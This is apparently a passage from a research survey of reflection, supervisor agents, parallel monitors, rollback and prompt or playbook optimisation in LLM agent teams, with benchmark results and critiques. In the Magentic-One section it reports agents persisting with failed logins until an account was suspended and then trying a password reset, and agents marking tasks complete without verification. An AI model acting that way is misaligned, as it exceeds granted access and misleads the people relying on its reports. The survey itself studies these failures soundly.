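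In a simulated kitchen, a robot without checks succeeded in 2 of 40 trials, ten on each of four tasks. Checks before and after each step raised this to 13, and reusing the saved explanations in later attempts raised it to 18. Adding a second robot saved time but left the total at 18. The rise from 2 to 13 is unlikely to be due to chance. It is less certain that the explanations caused the rise from 13 to 18, because Yuan and colleagues did not test a robot that repeated the task without them. With the checks alone, the robot picked up the carrot, found the microwave door shut and had to put the carrot down again. With the saved explanations, it opened the door first, and the average time for a successful microwave run dropped from 14.0 to 8.3 seconds.

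### Rules or a model as the critic

Zhang, Chen and Feng (2026), in *Behavioral Controllability of Agentic Models for Information Extraction*, compared three systems that listed the datasets mentioned in up to 50 machine-learning papers. The first followed a fixed sequence of steps. The second was an agent with rules that scored each step, flagged problems such as an empty result and allowed up to two retries. The third added a diagnosis written by a language model. All three used the same 7-billion-parameter model.

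The fixed sequence produced 158 records, the agent with rules 165 and the agent with written diagnoses 168. The two agents logged far more activity to reach these similar totals. Their shared log ran to about 50,000 lines, with more than 2,000 mentions of retries, compared with about 7,000 lines for the fixed sequence. Because the agents shared a log, it is unclear how much of this activity was due to the written diagnoses.

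Nobody checked the records against a complete list, and each system ran only once, so even the small increase may not be an improvement. The agent with written diagnoses found 30 records that the fixed sequence missed but missed 20 that the fixed sequence found, and the two agreed on 161. Most of the change therefore came with the rules, retries and memory, and very little with the language model's critique.

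Two cases from the logs help explain why. In one, the rules twice sent the agent back to a paper because it had found no datasets. The paper was about the theory of decision processes, so it may well have used none. In the other, the language model correctly flagged that the agent had probably read only the start of a paper, and recommended reading the experiments section. The advice was good, but the agent had no tool for fetching a particular section.

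### How loops fail in use

Some reflections contain no useful critique. In a pilot for *ReFlect* (2026), a Qwen and a Llama model were each instructed to reflect while solving 60 problems. At least 90% of the reflections sampled were boilerplate, such as a statement that the work was on track. Reflection changed the course of only one run, by Qwen, where it replaced one wrong answer with another. It also added 30–60% more text, and a quarter of the Llama runs hit the output limit.

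Other agents repeat the same diagnosis. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) re-analysed logs of Reflexion with GPT-3.5 on ALFWorld. In 16 of the 50 tasks that needed any reflection, at least half of the later notes were near-copies of earlier ones. Those 16 tasks took 7.6 trials on average, compared with 1.5 for the others. The paper also reports that none of the 121 notes in the 16 tasks named the right object. In one task, the agent was meant to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, but 14 notes in a row were about a tomato and a microwave. However, the researchers inferred each task from a file name, and a mismatch between files and logs would also make the notes appear to name the wrong object.

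The repetition could also be a result of the tasks being hard, not the reason the agent struggled with them, so Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 tasks with an empty memory. The agent solved two of them on the first trial, compared with seven and eight trials when it had its notes, so the notes were holding it back on those two. It failed to solve the other 14 within ten trials, even though the original runs had solved them in 2 to 14 trials. Either something besides the memory had changed, or even poor notes helped somewhat.

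Uninformative feedback makes an agent more likely to misdiagnose its failure. In a case from *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), an agent looking for a cloth picked up a hand towel. The simulator lets it hold only one object, so whenever it tried to pick up something else, it got the response "Nothing happens", which the simulator also returns for an impossible action. The agent couldn't tell which of the two had occurred, and it carried an incorrect reflection into later attempts. *BenchTrace* (2026) separately tests whether agents can detect, locate and explain a failure, and wrong explanations made up the largest share of bad reflections.

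Dixit and colleagues replaced the agent's own account with a program's list of the actions that had got no response and those the agent had repeated. The measure of repetition fell from 0.64 to 0.10, and 86% of notes now named the right object. But the agent solved only 3 of the 16 tasks, one more than with no memory. The extra success came in a task where the agent had kept following a search route from a different room layout. Limiting the number of notes would not have helped much there, because a limit removes the oldest notes rather than the wrong ones, and the agent can write the same mistake down again.

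Needless edits do the most direct damage. In *MAR* (2025), one HumanEval problem asked for the sum of the squares of the positive odd integers in a list. After a failed attempt, the reflection was based on the function's name, `double_the_difference`, instead of the task, and it led the agent to rewrite the whole program to double a difference. Even accurate feedback can lead to a harmful rewrite. Dixit and colleagues gave an agent the exact failing tests on four HumanEval problems where its notes had been repetitive. It still solved two of the four, but one of the two was different. It solved the new one on its first attempt, before any reflection, and failed one it had previously solved with its repetitive notes.

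## How does a supervisor agent watch and correct a team?

Unlike an agent that critiques itself, a supervisor can follow several agents at once. Developers use the word for two different jobs, however. A manager divides a task, assigns the parts and decides who works next. A supervisor inspects the work and steps in when something looks wrong. A manager can hand out work without checking any of it, and a supervisor can check work that it didn't assign. Many systems give both jobs to one agent, which makes it hard to tell which job improved the results. (Some large software projects separate them again, into planners, workers and judges.)

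### What goes wrong in a team

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, sorted the failures of seven multi-agent frameworks into 14 types. These types fall into three groups, which *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) summarises as faulty system design (for example, a missing rule for when to stop), misalignment between agents (for example, one ignoring another's input), and missing or incorrect verification. In an early set of more than 200 runs, these groups made up 42%, 37% and 21% of failures respectively, according to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

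On these figures, a better check of the finished work would address only about a fifth of the failures. A supervisor that watches the run could also catch some of the rest. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues' argument that better models alone will not solve the problem, since even capable individuals fail in a badly structured organisation.

The shares are uncertain. The collection has grown to 1,642 runs, which *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) says a language model labelled. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that model judges can disagree about why a team failed even when given the same material.

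In more recent models, incorrect verification does occur more often in failed runs than in successful ones. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* applied the taxonomy to its own agents' runs and found a larger gap for this error than for any other type. With Gemini-3-Flash, it appeared in 66% of failures and 14% of successes, and with GPT-OSS-120B, in 94% of failures and 50% of successes. The link is partly circular, because an agent that checks a wrong answer and submits it anyway has almost by definition verified it incorrectly.

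A supervisor also needs some power over what happens after it notices an error. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists "detection without consequence" as a separate type of failure. A check that changes nothing can even do harm, since *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* warns that superficial monitoring can make an unreliable system look trustworthy.

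### A manager that tracks progress

Fourney, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Magentic-One*, gave both jobs to one agent, the Orchestrator. It directs four others, which browse the web, read files, write code and run it. The Orchestrator keeps two records. The task ledger contains known facts, facts to look up or work out, educated guesses and a plan. For the progress ledger, the Orchestrator answers five questions before each step:

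1. Is the request fully satisfied?
2. Is the team repeating itself?
3. Is it making progress?
4. Which agent should act next?
5. What should that agent do?

Questions 1 to 3 are for supervision, and 4 and 5 are for management. A counter goes up whenever the Orchestrator detects a loop or a lack of progress. When the count passes two, the Orchestrator considers what went wrong and what it has learned, then revises the task ledger and the plan. All the agents clear their contexts and start on the new plan. This is similar to Reflexion, except that a stall, rather than a failed attempt, triggers the reflection.

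Magentic-One, using GPT-4o and o1-preview, correctly answered 38% of the test questions in GAIA, a benchmark that requires several steps of browsing, reading files or computing. That was close to the best systems of late 2024, though people scored 92%. A task could cost several dollars and take tens of minutes.

Fourney and colleagues tested the Orchestrator by replacing it with a simpler one that only chose which agent would act next. Performance on GAIA's validation questions fell by 31%. The simpler version lacked the ledgers, a plan, loop detection and explicit instructions to the agents, so the drop reflects the loss of all of these, and it is unknown how much comes from the progress ledger. Removing a worker agent reduced performance by 21% to 39%, depending on the agent.

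Fourney and colleagues also had GPT-4o label the problems in the team's logs. The most common problem was that agents persisted with actions that weren't working, and the second was that they marked tasks complete without enough verification. The Orchestrator answers questions about both in the progress ledger, so it must often have answered wrongly or failed to act on a correct answer.

The ledger also has no question about whether an action is allowed. When a configuration error stopped the agents from logging in to a test website, they kept trying until the account was suspended, then tried to reset its password.

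### A supervisor that steps in when a rule fires

SupervisorAgent, which Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Stop Wasting Your Tokens*, assigns no work. Developers add it to an existing team without changing the other agents. Reviewing every step with a language model would be expensive, so a filter made of fixed rules decides when to call the supervisor. The reason for the call limits what the supervisor can do. These are the settings for GAIA:

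| Trigger | Permitted actions |
| --- | --- |
| An error, such as a failed tool call | Give guidance, correct the observation, call a verifier |
| Every eighth step, or five identical tool calls in a row | Approve, give guidance |
| A tool result longer than 3,000 characters | Correct the observation |

The filter also calls the supervisor when a worker submits its final report, which the supervisor condenses for the manager.

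The supervisor receives the overall task, the worker's subtask, a trace of the worker's recent actions and a summary of its latest step. If the filter flags possible inefficiency, the supervisor also receives the global trace, which covers all the agents' interactions.

If the supervisor approves, the run continues unchanged. If it gives guidance, it adds a hint to the end of the tool result. Correcting an observation is more drastic, because the supervisor replaces the tool result with its own version and the worker never sees the original. A verifier is a separate agent with tools that investigates a question and adds its findings to the result.

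The option to approve is important because repetition is often harmless, as the runs with Gemini-3-Flash showed. The supervisor is prompted to compare the work needed to let the worker finish with the work needed to start on a new path. In the prompt's example, an agent that has reached page 10 of a 13-page table should carry on. The supervisor can give guidance at most twice per subtask, so that it doesn't get stuck in a loop itself.

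In one GAIA task, a team had to identify the brand of a dog harness in a picture, find a story the brand had published on 8 December 2022 and name the meat in it. While the worker was paging through an 82-page blog, the supervisor told it to search for the date instead. The worker found the story, and the supervisor cut the worker's report from 47,902 characters to 1,438, keeping the answer, bacon. The unsupervised team sent out three search agents in turn and found nothing, but it was searching a different brand's website. The supervisor's published guidance does not address identifying the brand, so the supervised run may simply have started from a better guess.

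On the full GAIA validation set, supervision reduced token use but did not raise the success rate. Using GPT-4.1, the team answered 84 of 165 questions correctly with or without the supervisor. With it, the team answered two more questions correctly at the hardest level and two fewer at the middle level. Average token use per question fell 30%, from 528,000 to 371,000, including the supervisor's own tokens. Average time per question rose 37%, from 234 to 321 seconds.

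Lin and colleagues tested five other benchmarks with a smaller model, Qwen3-32B:

| Benchmark | Score without supervisor | Score with supervisor | Change in tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM-Hard (arithmetic problems) | 74.3 | 75.5 | −9% |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 30.0 | 36.7 | −19% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 92.1 | 92.7 | −24% |
| MBPP (programming) | 85.7 | 84.4 | −7% |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 81.1 | 79.8 | −6% |

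Token use fell on all five benchmarks, but scores rose on three and fell on two. The largest gain, on AIME, was two problems out of 30, and the gain on HumanEval was one problem. These results are good evidence that the supervisor saves tokens, but very little evidence that it makes the team more accurate.

Removing the function that shortens tool results reduced the saving on GAIA from 30% to 16%, but it also removed almost all of the extra delay, so a developer who cares about speed might prefer to leave it out. The team answered 79 questions without error correction, 80 without guidance and 82 without shortening. All three versions did worse than the team with no supervisor, which suggests that the differences are mostly noise, although Lin and colleagues conclude that correction and guidance are needed for accuracy.

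Supervision looked better on 30 GAIA questions that used especially many tokens, where token use halved and the number of correct answers rose from 12 to 14. But a question that uses unusually many tokens in one run will probably use fewer in the next even without supervision, so selecting questions this way can exaggerate the reduction.

How many tokens SupervisorAgent saves also depends on what it is compared with. AWorld, another agent framework, has a built-in guard agent that checks facts. On the 30 token-heavy questions, SupervisorAgent used 37% fewer tokens than the guard, but 45% more than AWorld with no check. AWorld got 7 answers right with no check, 9 with the guard and 11 with SupervisorAgent. On the full GAIA set, AWorld used 128,000 tokens per question and got 60% right, while the supervised team used more tokens and got 51% right. AWorld relies more on external tools, whose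 use isn't included in the token count.

Shortening tool results can also remove something the worker needs. Lin and colleagues found that seemingly useless page code and signs that a text had been cut off were useful to the agents, and that removing too much of this could lower performance.

### Checking in parallel and rolling back

SupervisorAgent adds delay because the worker waits for it. COCO (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) lets the workflow continue during the check. Its agents work in sequence, each using the output of the one before. When an agent at a risky point finishes, a monitor starts reading its output while the next agent works. Developers choose these points by hand or through trial runs.

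The monitor reports whether an agent's output contains an error, how confident it is, what kind of error it found, why the output is wrong and what a correction must satisfy. If it reports an error with high enough confidence, the harness restores the state saved before that agent ran. The agent then tries again with the failed output and the diagnosis in its prompt, and the steps that depended on the old output run again too. Because the team doesn't wait for the monitor, some work is wasted when it finds an error. The design also suits only actions that the harness can undo.

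In what Liang and colleagues call bidirectional reflection, the monitor explains the error and the agent reasons about the explanation before answering again. They do this only once, so the exchange can't go on indefinitely. The monitor can also run on a different model from the agent, in the hope that disagreements between the two models will expose errors that one model would miss in its own work.

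The headline result is an average improvement of 6.5%. It compares a workflow of Qwen3-8B agents with the same kind of workflow plus a Llama-3.1-8B monitor, averaged over two sets of questions, a programming benchmark and a writing task. The average score rose from 69.9 to 74.4, so the gain is 6.5% in relative terms and 4.5 points in absolute terms. Other pairs of models gave different results:

| Worker | Monitor | Average score | Gain over no monitor |
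| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4 | 4.5 points |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 74.2 | 4.3 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 63.6 | 5.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 58.5 | 0.4 points |

Qwen was a much better monitor for the Llama worker than Llama itself, but Qwen is also the stronger model, so its ability may matter more than its being a different model. For the Qwen worker, a weaker monitor from another family did about as well as Qwen itself. This is some evidence that making different errors can make up for lower ability, though the two scores are only 0.2 points apart.

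Liang and colleagues also report that COCO reaches 95.1% of the score of a model about 30 times larger. Qwen3-8B reaches 88% of the larger model's score without a workflow or a monitor. On GSM-Hard, the workflow without a monitor scored 64.0, below the single model's 68.1, so most of COCO's gain there only recovers the points lost by using the workflow.

In ablations on GSM-Hard and MBPP, the workflow alone averaged 64.5, and COCO without reflection or step-by-step reasoning reached 69.0. Adding step-by-step reasoning raised the score to 71.5, and adding reflection as well raised it to 72.1. Adding reflection without step-by-step reasoning lowered the score from 69.0 to 68.3. Liang and colleagues suspect that the failed output in the prompt confused the model. This would fit the running-total experiment, where past errors led to new ones.

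Running the monitor in parallel can keep it from slowing the workflow, but it still uses extra computation. On GSM-Hard, the workflow took 15.6 seconds per problem without a monitor, 15.0 with the Llama monitor and 22.7 with the Qwen monitor. Liang and colleagues added an analysis step to the baseline to bring its computation closer to COCO's, but they don't report token counts. The tasks were also short, so the experiment provides little evidence about teams that work for hours.

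### Previewing a repair

Rolling back helps only if the second attempt is better. iCORE (July 2026) checks a proposed repair before accepting it. *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation—Obligation Coupling* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that keeps three linked records: what the agents did and produced, what work remains and who is responsible for it, and which actions and evidence justify each change in the work's status. If a worker in the web shop reports that the invoices are fixed but provides no test result, the harness can log the report without marking the job as done.

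An audit starts when progress has stalled for a set number of rounds, a claim lacks evidence, another agent would be clearly better suited to a job, or an overall quality score drops too low. The stall counter resembles Magentic-One's, but it measures progress by a rule fixed in advance rather than by a language model's judgment. The records can also mark work as a duplicate, so the team no longer has to finish it. Duplication doesn't trigger an audit by itself, though it may lead to a stall that does.

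The repair then goes through four steps:

1. The monitor identifies the affected work, the missing or invalid evidence and the agents who could take over.
2. It fixes the list of work items on which it will judge the repair.
3. A rule selects the agent with authority over the problem, and that agent, not the monitor, proposes a repair.
4. The harness works out the state that the repair would produce, and accepts it only if every change has valid evidence, the serious defects are gone and the quality score for the listed items is no lower than before.

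The quality score averages the share of the work that has valid evidence behind it and the share assigned to a suitable agent. Fixing the list of jobs in advance prevents an agent from raising the score by deleting a difficult job.

Zhang and colleagues tested iCORE on small artificial tasks, using three agents and deliberately introduced faults. They compared it with a system that kept the same three records but never intervened. Auditing raised the share of required work that was correct at the end from 64% to 79% with scripted agents, and from 36% to 67% with a language model. Recording more information without intervening did not help. The best systems with partial records or none reached 67% and 50%, which was higher than the system that kept all three records. Auditing improved on those results by 12 and 17 points, rather than 15 and 31.

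None of the 620 recorded interventions lowered the quality score, but this only confirms that the software works as designed, because the preview rejects any repair that would lower the score. The language model had only half a billion parameters, and it chose from a list of possible actions instead of writing its own. The preview's reliability also depends on the quality of its tests.

### When does a central coordinator help?

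Tests of these systems mostly compare a team with and without a supervisor. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied whether to use a team at all. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, as single agents and as four kinds of team. In the centralised team, an orchestrator both assigned the work and cross-checked the results, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these two roles. All systems had the same prompts and tools, and were meant to have the same computing budget.

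| Benchmark | Single agent | Centralised team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | about 32% | about 32% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 62.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 52.2% | 50.6% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 27.8% |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 28.2% |

Averaged over the six benchmarks, the team scored 44% and the single agent 45.5%, but the team did much better on the financial tasks and much worse on PlanCraft. In the financial tasks, agents could study news, company filings and business operations in parallel, and the orchestrator combined their findings. In PlanCraft, each step depends on the one before. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted it. The team gave one agent the recipe and another the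 inventory, though every agent could already see the inventory, and only the third agent did anything useful.

The centralised team limited errors better than a team with no coordination, and it scored higher on five of the six benchmarks, all except Terminal-Bench. The uncoordinated team is a weak baseline, though, because it joined its agents' answers together without comparing them. The centralised team also kept track of information better than a single agent did. Errors in which an agent overlooked something already established fell from 16–25% to 8%.

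Kim and colleagues also report that errors are amplified 17.2 times in uncoordinated teams and 4.4 times in centralised ones. These figures are estimates, based on the tokens in the logs, of how much extra work coordination failures caused, not of how many more wrong answers the teams gave. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. Error amplification also did not significantly predict success once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams.

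Kim and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. This fits how revision works, since a more accurate agent leaves fewer errors to fix and more right answers to spoil. On the three benchmarks where the single agent scored above 45%, the centralised team did worse than the single agent. On the three below 45%, the team did better on one, the same on another and worse on the third. The threshold is only a rough guide because there were just six benchmarks, and the statistical evidence for it weakens after correction for the number of effects tested.

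The small token budget may have put the teams at a disadvantage, because several agents had to share it. Each system had about 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial on average, a small fraction of what Lin and colleagues' team of agents used on a GAIA question. It is also unclear how equal the budgets were. Kim and colleagues report almost identical success rates for the single agent and the centralised team, but three times as many successes per thousand tokens for the single agent, which would be impossible if both had used the same number of tokens.

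They also mixed strong and weak models within centralised teams on the web research tasks. In all three model families, strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers under a strong one. This suggests that a developer who can afford only some strong models would do better to use them as workers. The result may not apply to an agent that only supervises, because a poor supervisor can replace good work with something worse, whereas a poor orchestrator can still pass it on.

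## How can performance measures guide agents during a task?

In Magentic-One, a language model judges whether the team is making progress. A harness can instead measure progress from a record of what the agents did, for example by counting how many of an agent's last ten moves took it somewhere new. Beckenbauer, Löwe and colleagues (2025), in *Orchestrator*, built a system that scores agents this way while they search a maze and changes their instructions according to the scores. They call this "benchmark-driven introspection". The benchmark is a set of measures updated during the task, not a collection of test questions, and the introspection consists mostly of calculating those measures.

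### Turning behaviour into a score

The scores use ideas from active inference, a theory from neuroscience about how agents perceive, learn and act under uncertainty. An active-inference agent uses a model of its surroundings to predict what it will observe. *EcoNet* (2025), a paper on managing household energy, explains that surprisal measures how improbable an observation was under that model, and that free energy is an upper bound on surprisal. An agent that lowers its free energy gets better at inferring the causes of its observations. When it chooses actions, it balances exploring to reduce uncertainty against reaching its goals.

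Orchestrator keeps this balance but not the calculation, which needs probabilities that a commercial language model doesn't reveal. Beckenbauer and colleagues use two substitutes, a measure of information gain (*U*) and a measure of cost (*C*):

*F* = *U* − *C*

They call *F* free energy, but in active inference lower is better, and here higher is better.

The system has three kinds of node. The planning node supplies a fixed list of steps, such as looking around, choosing a direction and marking a dead end. The execution nodes are language models that move through the maze, and the experiments used two of them. The orchestration node is another language model, which keeps a shared record. Each round goes as follows:

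1. An execution node receives the plan, its own state and a list of the places its teammate has explored.
2. It looks around and moves, with one tool call per step.
3. After each step, the harness calculates *F* and how much it has changed.
4. The harness puts the agent in one of four performance categories and adjusts its weights for exploring, efficient execution, coordination and backtracking.
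5. It uses the weights to score each open direction and adds the scores to the agent's prompt.
6. The orchestration node reviews all the agents. It can correct wrongly marked dead ends, suggest areas to explore and give each agent a short instruction for the next round.

*U* comes from the entropy of the agent's message, which measures how varied its tokens are:

*H* = −Σ *p*ⱼ log *p*ⱼ

where *p*ⱼ is the probability of token *j*. A message that repeats a single word has an entropy of zero. Beckenbauer and colleagues normalise the result and define *U* as −*H*.

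*C* is the average of five terms. Suppose an agent has tried to move 25 times and hit a wall five times. Its 20 successful moves took it to 8 different positions, and two of them led back into a known dead end. Its last ten moves covered 4 positions. With an invented backtracking ratio of 0.3 and oscillation penalty of 0.2, the printed formulas give:

| Cost term | Printed formula | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
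| Movement | 1 − moves / attempted moves | 0.2 |
| Exploration | 1 − different positions / moves | 0.6 |
| Backtracking | Backtracking ratio + 1.5 × oscillation penalty | 0.6 |
| Dead ends | 1 − dead-end revisits / moves | 0.9 |
| Oscillation | 1 − different recent positions / recent moves | 0.6 |

The dead-end formula is backwards. An agent that never returned to a dead end would get the maximum penalty of 1, and each revisit would lower it. The text describes revisits as something to penalise, so the term should presumably be revisits divided by moves, which is 0.1 here. That changes *C* from 0.58 to 0.42.

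The sign of *U* doesn't fit the text either. Normalised entropy lies between 0 and 1, so *U* = −*H* is never positive, yet the system counts an agent as exploring well only if *U* is above 0.6. The text treats high uncertainty as productive, which suggests that *U* should be *H*. The derivation in the appendix supports the minus sign, but it includes a constant that the final formula drops. Restoring that constant would make *U* positive but would reward repetitive messages. The software may use the right signs, but nobody could rebuild it reliably from the printed formulas.

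With *U* = *H* and the corrected dead-end term, the thresholds work as described:

| | *C* below 0.4 | *C* above 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *U* above 0.6 | Explores well, moves efficiently | Explores well, moves inefficiently |
| *U* below 0.6 | Moves efficiently, explores little | Does both badly |

If the agent's message has an entropy of 0.7, then *F* = 0.7 − 0.42 = 0.28, and the agent explores well but moves inefficiently. The harness then raises the weight on efficient execution, say from 1.0 to 1.2. Suppose going north rates 0.6 for exploration and 0.2 for efficiency, and going east rates 0.2 and 0.6. The two directions were tied at 0.8, but north now scores 0.84 and east 0.92, so the prompt favours east. Under the printed formulas, *F* would be −1.28 and the same agent would fall into the worst category.

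Varied wording is also doubtful evidence that an agent is learning about a maze. The agents' prompt forbids them to explain their reasoning, so their messages may contain little more than a tool call.

### The maze results

Beckenbauer and colleagues tested the system on five easy mazes (12 by 12 tiles), five medium (18 by 18) and five hard (25 by 25). A run succeeded if any agent reached the exit within two hours and within a step limit of 2.5 times the number of tiles. The table gives successes and runs, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

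| Model and set-up | Easy | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-nano, alone | 11/34, 32% (19–49) | 10/33, 30% (17–47) | – |
| GPT-4.1-nano, scores | 10/10, 100% (72–100) | 26/36, 72% (56–84) | 22/26, 85% (66–94) |
| GPT-4.1-nano, scores and orchestration node | – | 25/25, 100% (87–100) | 23/32, 72% (55–84) |
| GPT-5-nano, alone | 0/10, 0% (0–28) | 0/11, 0% (0–26) | – |
| GPT-5-nano, scores | 10/10, 100% (72–100) | 20/25, 80% (61–91) | 23/36, 64% (48–78) |
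| GPT-5-nano, scores and orchestration node | – | 20/24, 83% (64–93) | 23/30, 77% (59–88) |

The scored agents did far better than the unassisted one with both models. The evidence for the orchestration node is weaker. On medium mazes, GPT-4.1-nano improved clearly with the node, from 72% to 100%, but GPT-5-nano barely improved. On hard mazes, GPT-4.1-nano fell from 85% to 72% with the node while GPT-5-nano rose from 64% to 77%, and the intervals overlap in both cases. Across both models, there were 45 successes in 62 hard-maze runs without the node and 46 in 62 with it. Beckenbauer and colleagues suggest that the node may have overloaded GPT-4.1-nano on hard mazes, but chance would explain the fall just as well.

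The gain from the scores is hard to interpret because the baseline had one agent and the scored system had two. If one agent finds the exit 30% of the time, at least one of two independent agents would find it in about 51% of runs. The second agent could therefore explain a good part of the rise from 30% to 72%, though not GPT-5-nano's rise from zero. The scored agents also had a tool that calculated the shortest route back to the nearest unexplored opening and guided them along it step by step. It is unclear whether the unassisted agent had this tool too.

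The thresholds may also be overfitted to these mazes. Beckenbauer and colleagues chose 0.6 and 0.4 after trying several settings with three runs each. There were only five mazes per level, so they probably tuned and tested on the same ones. The intervals are too narrow, because repeated runs on five mazes provide less information than runs on separate mazes. They did not run an unassisted agent on the hard mazes, and both models were among the smallest available. Wasted effort is unusually easy to measure in a maze, so the results may not carry over to other tasks.

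The paper's introduction gives a baseline success rate of 11%, which doesn't match any rate in the table. The unassisted GPT-4.1-nano agent succeeded 11 times on easy mazes, so the 11% may be a count mistaken for a percentage. On medium mazes, the two models combined succeeded in 10 of 44 runs, or 23%. The paper also reports that GPT-5-nano improved by factors of 3.33 and 2.77, which is impossible from a baseline of zero.

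Even if the gain is real, it is little evidence of whether a model can judge its own work, because the agents received what this report calls external feedback. A program can detect when a wall stops a move and count revisited positions exactly. Four of the five cost terms are simple counts like these, and the backtracking term also depends on where the agent went. Only *U* depends on what the model wrote, and Beckenbauer and colleagues did not test the system without it.

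### Improving prompts between runs

Orchestrator's weights matter only for the current maze. Scores can also improve the instructions that an agent will use on later tasks, much as Reflexion's written notes help with the next attempt at the same task. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, do this by treating prompts as a population that evolves:

1. The optimiser picks a prompt, favouring those that hold the best score on many of the validation tasks.
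2. The system runs with that prompt on a few training tasks.
3. A language model reads the transcripts, the scores and any written feedback, such as compiler errors, and rewrites the prompt.
4. If the new prompt does better on the same few tasks, it joins the population and runs on the full validation set.
5. When the budget runs out, the optimiser returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

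In GEPA, the language model proposes changes to prompts, and measured results determine which ones are kept. Keeping prompts that excel at only some tasks also helps the search. With Qwen3-8B, GEPA improved the average score on four benchmarks by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when it always started from the best prompt overall.

Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six benchmarks of maths, question answering, fact checking, instruction following and privacy. GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score from 53.0 to 65.2, while MIPROv2, an earlier prompt optimiser, raised it to 58.7. GEPA also raised Qwen3-8B's average from 45.2 to 54.9. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights, raised Qwen3-8B's average to 48.9 using 24,000 runs per benchmark, while GEPA used roughly 1,800 to 7,100. Reinforcement learning still beat GEPA on competition maths, by 38% to 32%. Prompts that GEPA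 had written for Qwen3-8B also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9 points, so their benefits were not limited to one model.

### Notes that accumulate

GEPA rewrites whole prompts. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that repeated rewriting can destroy useful detail. In one run with an earlier method, a model rewrote 18,282 tokens of accumulated notes as 122 tokens, and accuracy dropped from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had achieved without notes.

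The ACE method keeps a "playbook" of separate entries. A generator attempts tasks, a reflector extracts lessons from the transcripts, and a curator turns the lessons into new entries. Ordinary code then merges the entries into the playbook and removes near-duplicates. Each entry has counters for how often the model has marked it helpful or harmful.

On AppWorld, where agents write code to operate everyday apps, ACE raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average score from 42.4 to 59.4, while GEPA raised it to 46.4. The score still reached 57.2 when ACE wasn't given the correct answers, because the agent could see whether its code ran. Labelling terms in financial documents provides no such signal. On that task, ACE raised accuracy from 70.7% to 78.3% with the answers, but only to 71.1% without them. Accuracy fell to 67.3% when ACE updated the playbook during the test itself, again without the answers.

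Later tests found that a playbook's effect on scores is unpredictable. In *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had ACE write three playbooks in each of 11 settings, using open models of 9 to 31 billion parameters. In one AppWorld setting, Qwen3.8-27B scored 78.4 with no playbook, and 82.5, 58.9 and 30.0 with the three it wrote. The runs that produced these playbooks differed only in task order and random sampling. The largest drop in any setting was 69.6 points.

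The model's own verdicts did not reveal the damage. One harmful entry told the agent always to give an answer when it finished a task, although many AppWorld tasks call for no answer. The reflector marked this entry as helpful 123 times and never as harmful. With rules like this in its prompt, the agent gave an answer on 69.0% of the tasks that call for none, compared with 37.5% without such rules.

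Pham and colleagues replaced these verdicts with an experiment. They grouped each playbook's entries into eight blocks, included each block at random in half of the practice runs, and compared success with and without it. They kept the blocks that helped, then tested the trimmed playbooks, the full playbooks and no playbook on fresh practice tasks and chose the best. Across ACE and a similar system, this method averaged 66.9, compared with 55.5 for the full playbooks, 54.1 for no playbook, and 53.8 for playbooks trimmed according to the model's own judgment. Measuring the lessons' effects therefore raised the average score by more than 11 points over the full playbooks, while relying on the model's judgment did not improve it. The method requires many extra runs on tasks that a program can score.

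Long playbooks can also reduce accuracy. *DeepEdu-F* (2026) followed an ACE agent that could add entries but not delete them. Validation accuracy peaked at 57% after 150 steps and had fallen to 7% by step 1,000, when the playbook held 919 entries. By then, most outputs contained no answer that the grader could extract.

The uncertainty remains with stronger models. *AgentStream* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) ran ACE with GPT-5.4 on six benchmarks without giving it the correct answers. The average score was 45.8 with no playbook, 47.1 with a separate playbook for each benchmark, and 42.4 with a single playbook for a mixed stream of tasks.

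*Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning for Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from a better-controlled comparison. It compared a trained agent that kept its playbook edits with the same agent when the harness discarded every edit, giving both the same number of attempts. On AppWorld, keeping the edits raised the score by about 0.105 on a scale from 0 to 1 by the second attempt (standard error 0.041). On Mastermind, a code-breaking game, the benefit faded after the third attempt.

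### Reflection by role in automated pricing

When several agents contribute to a decision, a single score doesn't show which of them made the mistake. *RASO* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this in a system that sets discounts and advertising budgets for products in an online marketplace. One agent diagnoses how a product is doing, a second adds specialist information, and a third makes the decision. The third agent must first write its reasoning as rules, for example that a product discounted for a holiday should have an advertising budget above 100. A reflection agent then checks the diagnosis, each rule and whether the decision follows from the rules, and the agent at fault tries again before anything changes in the shop.

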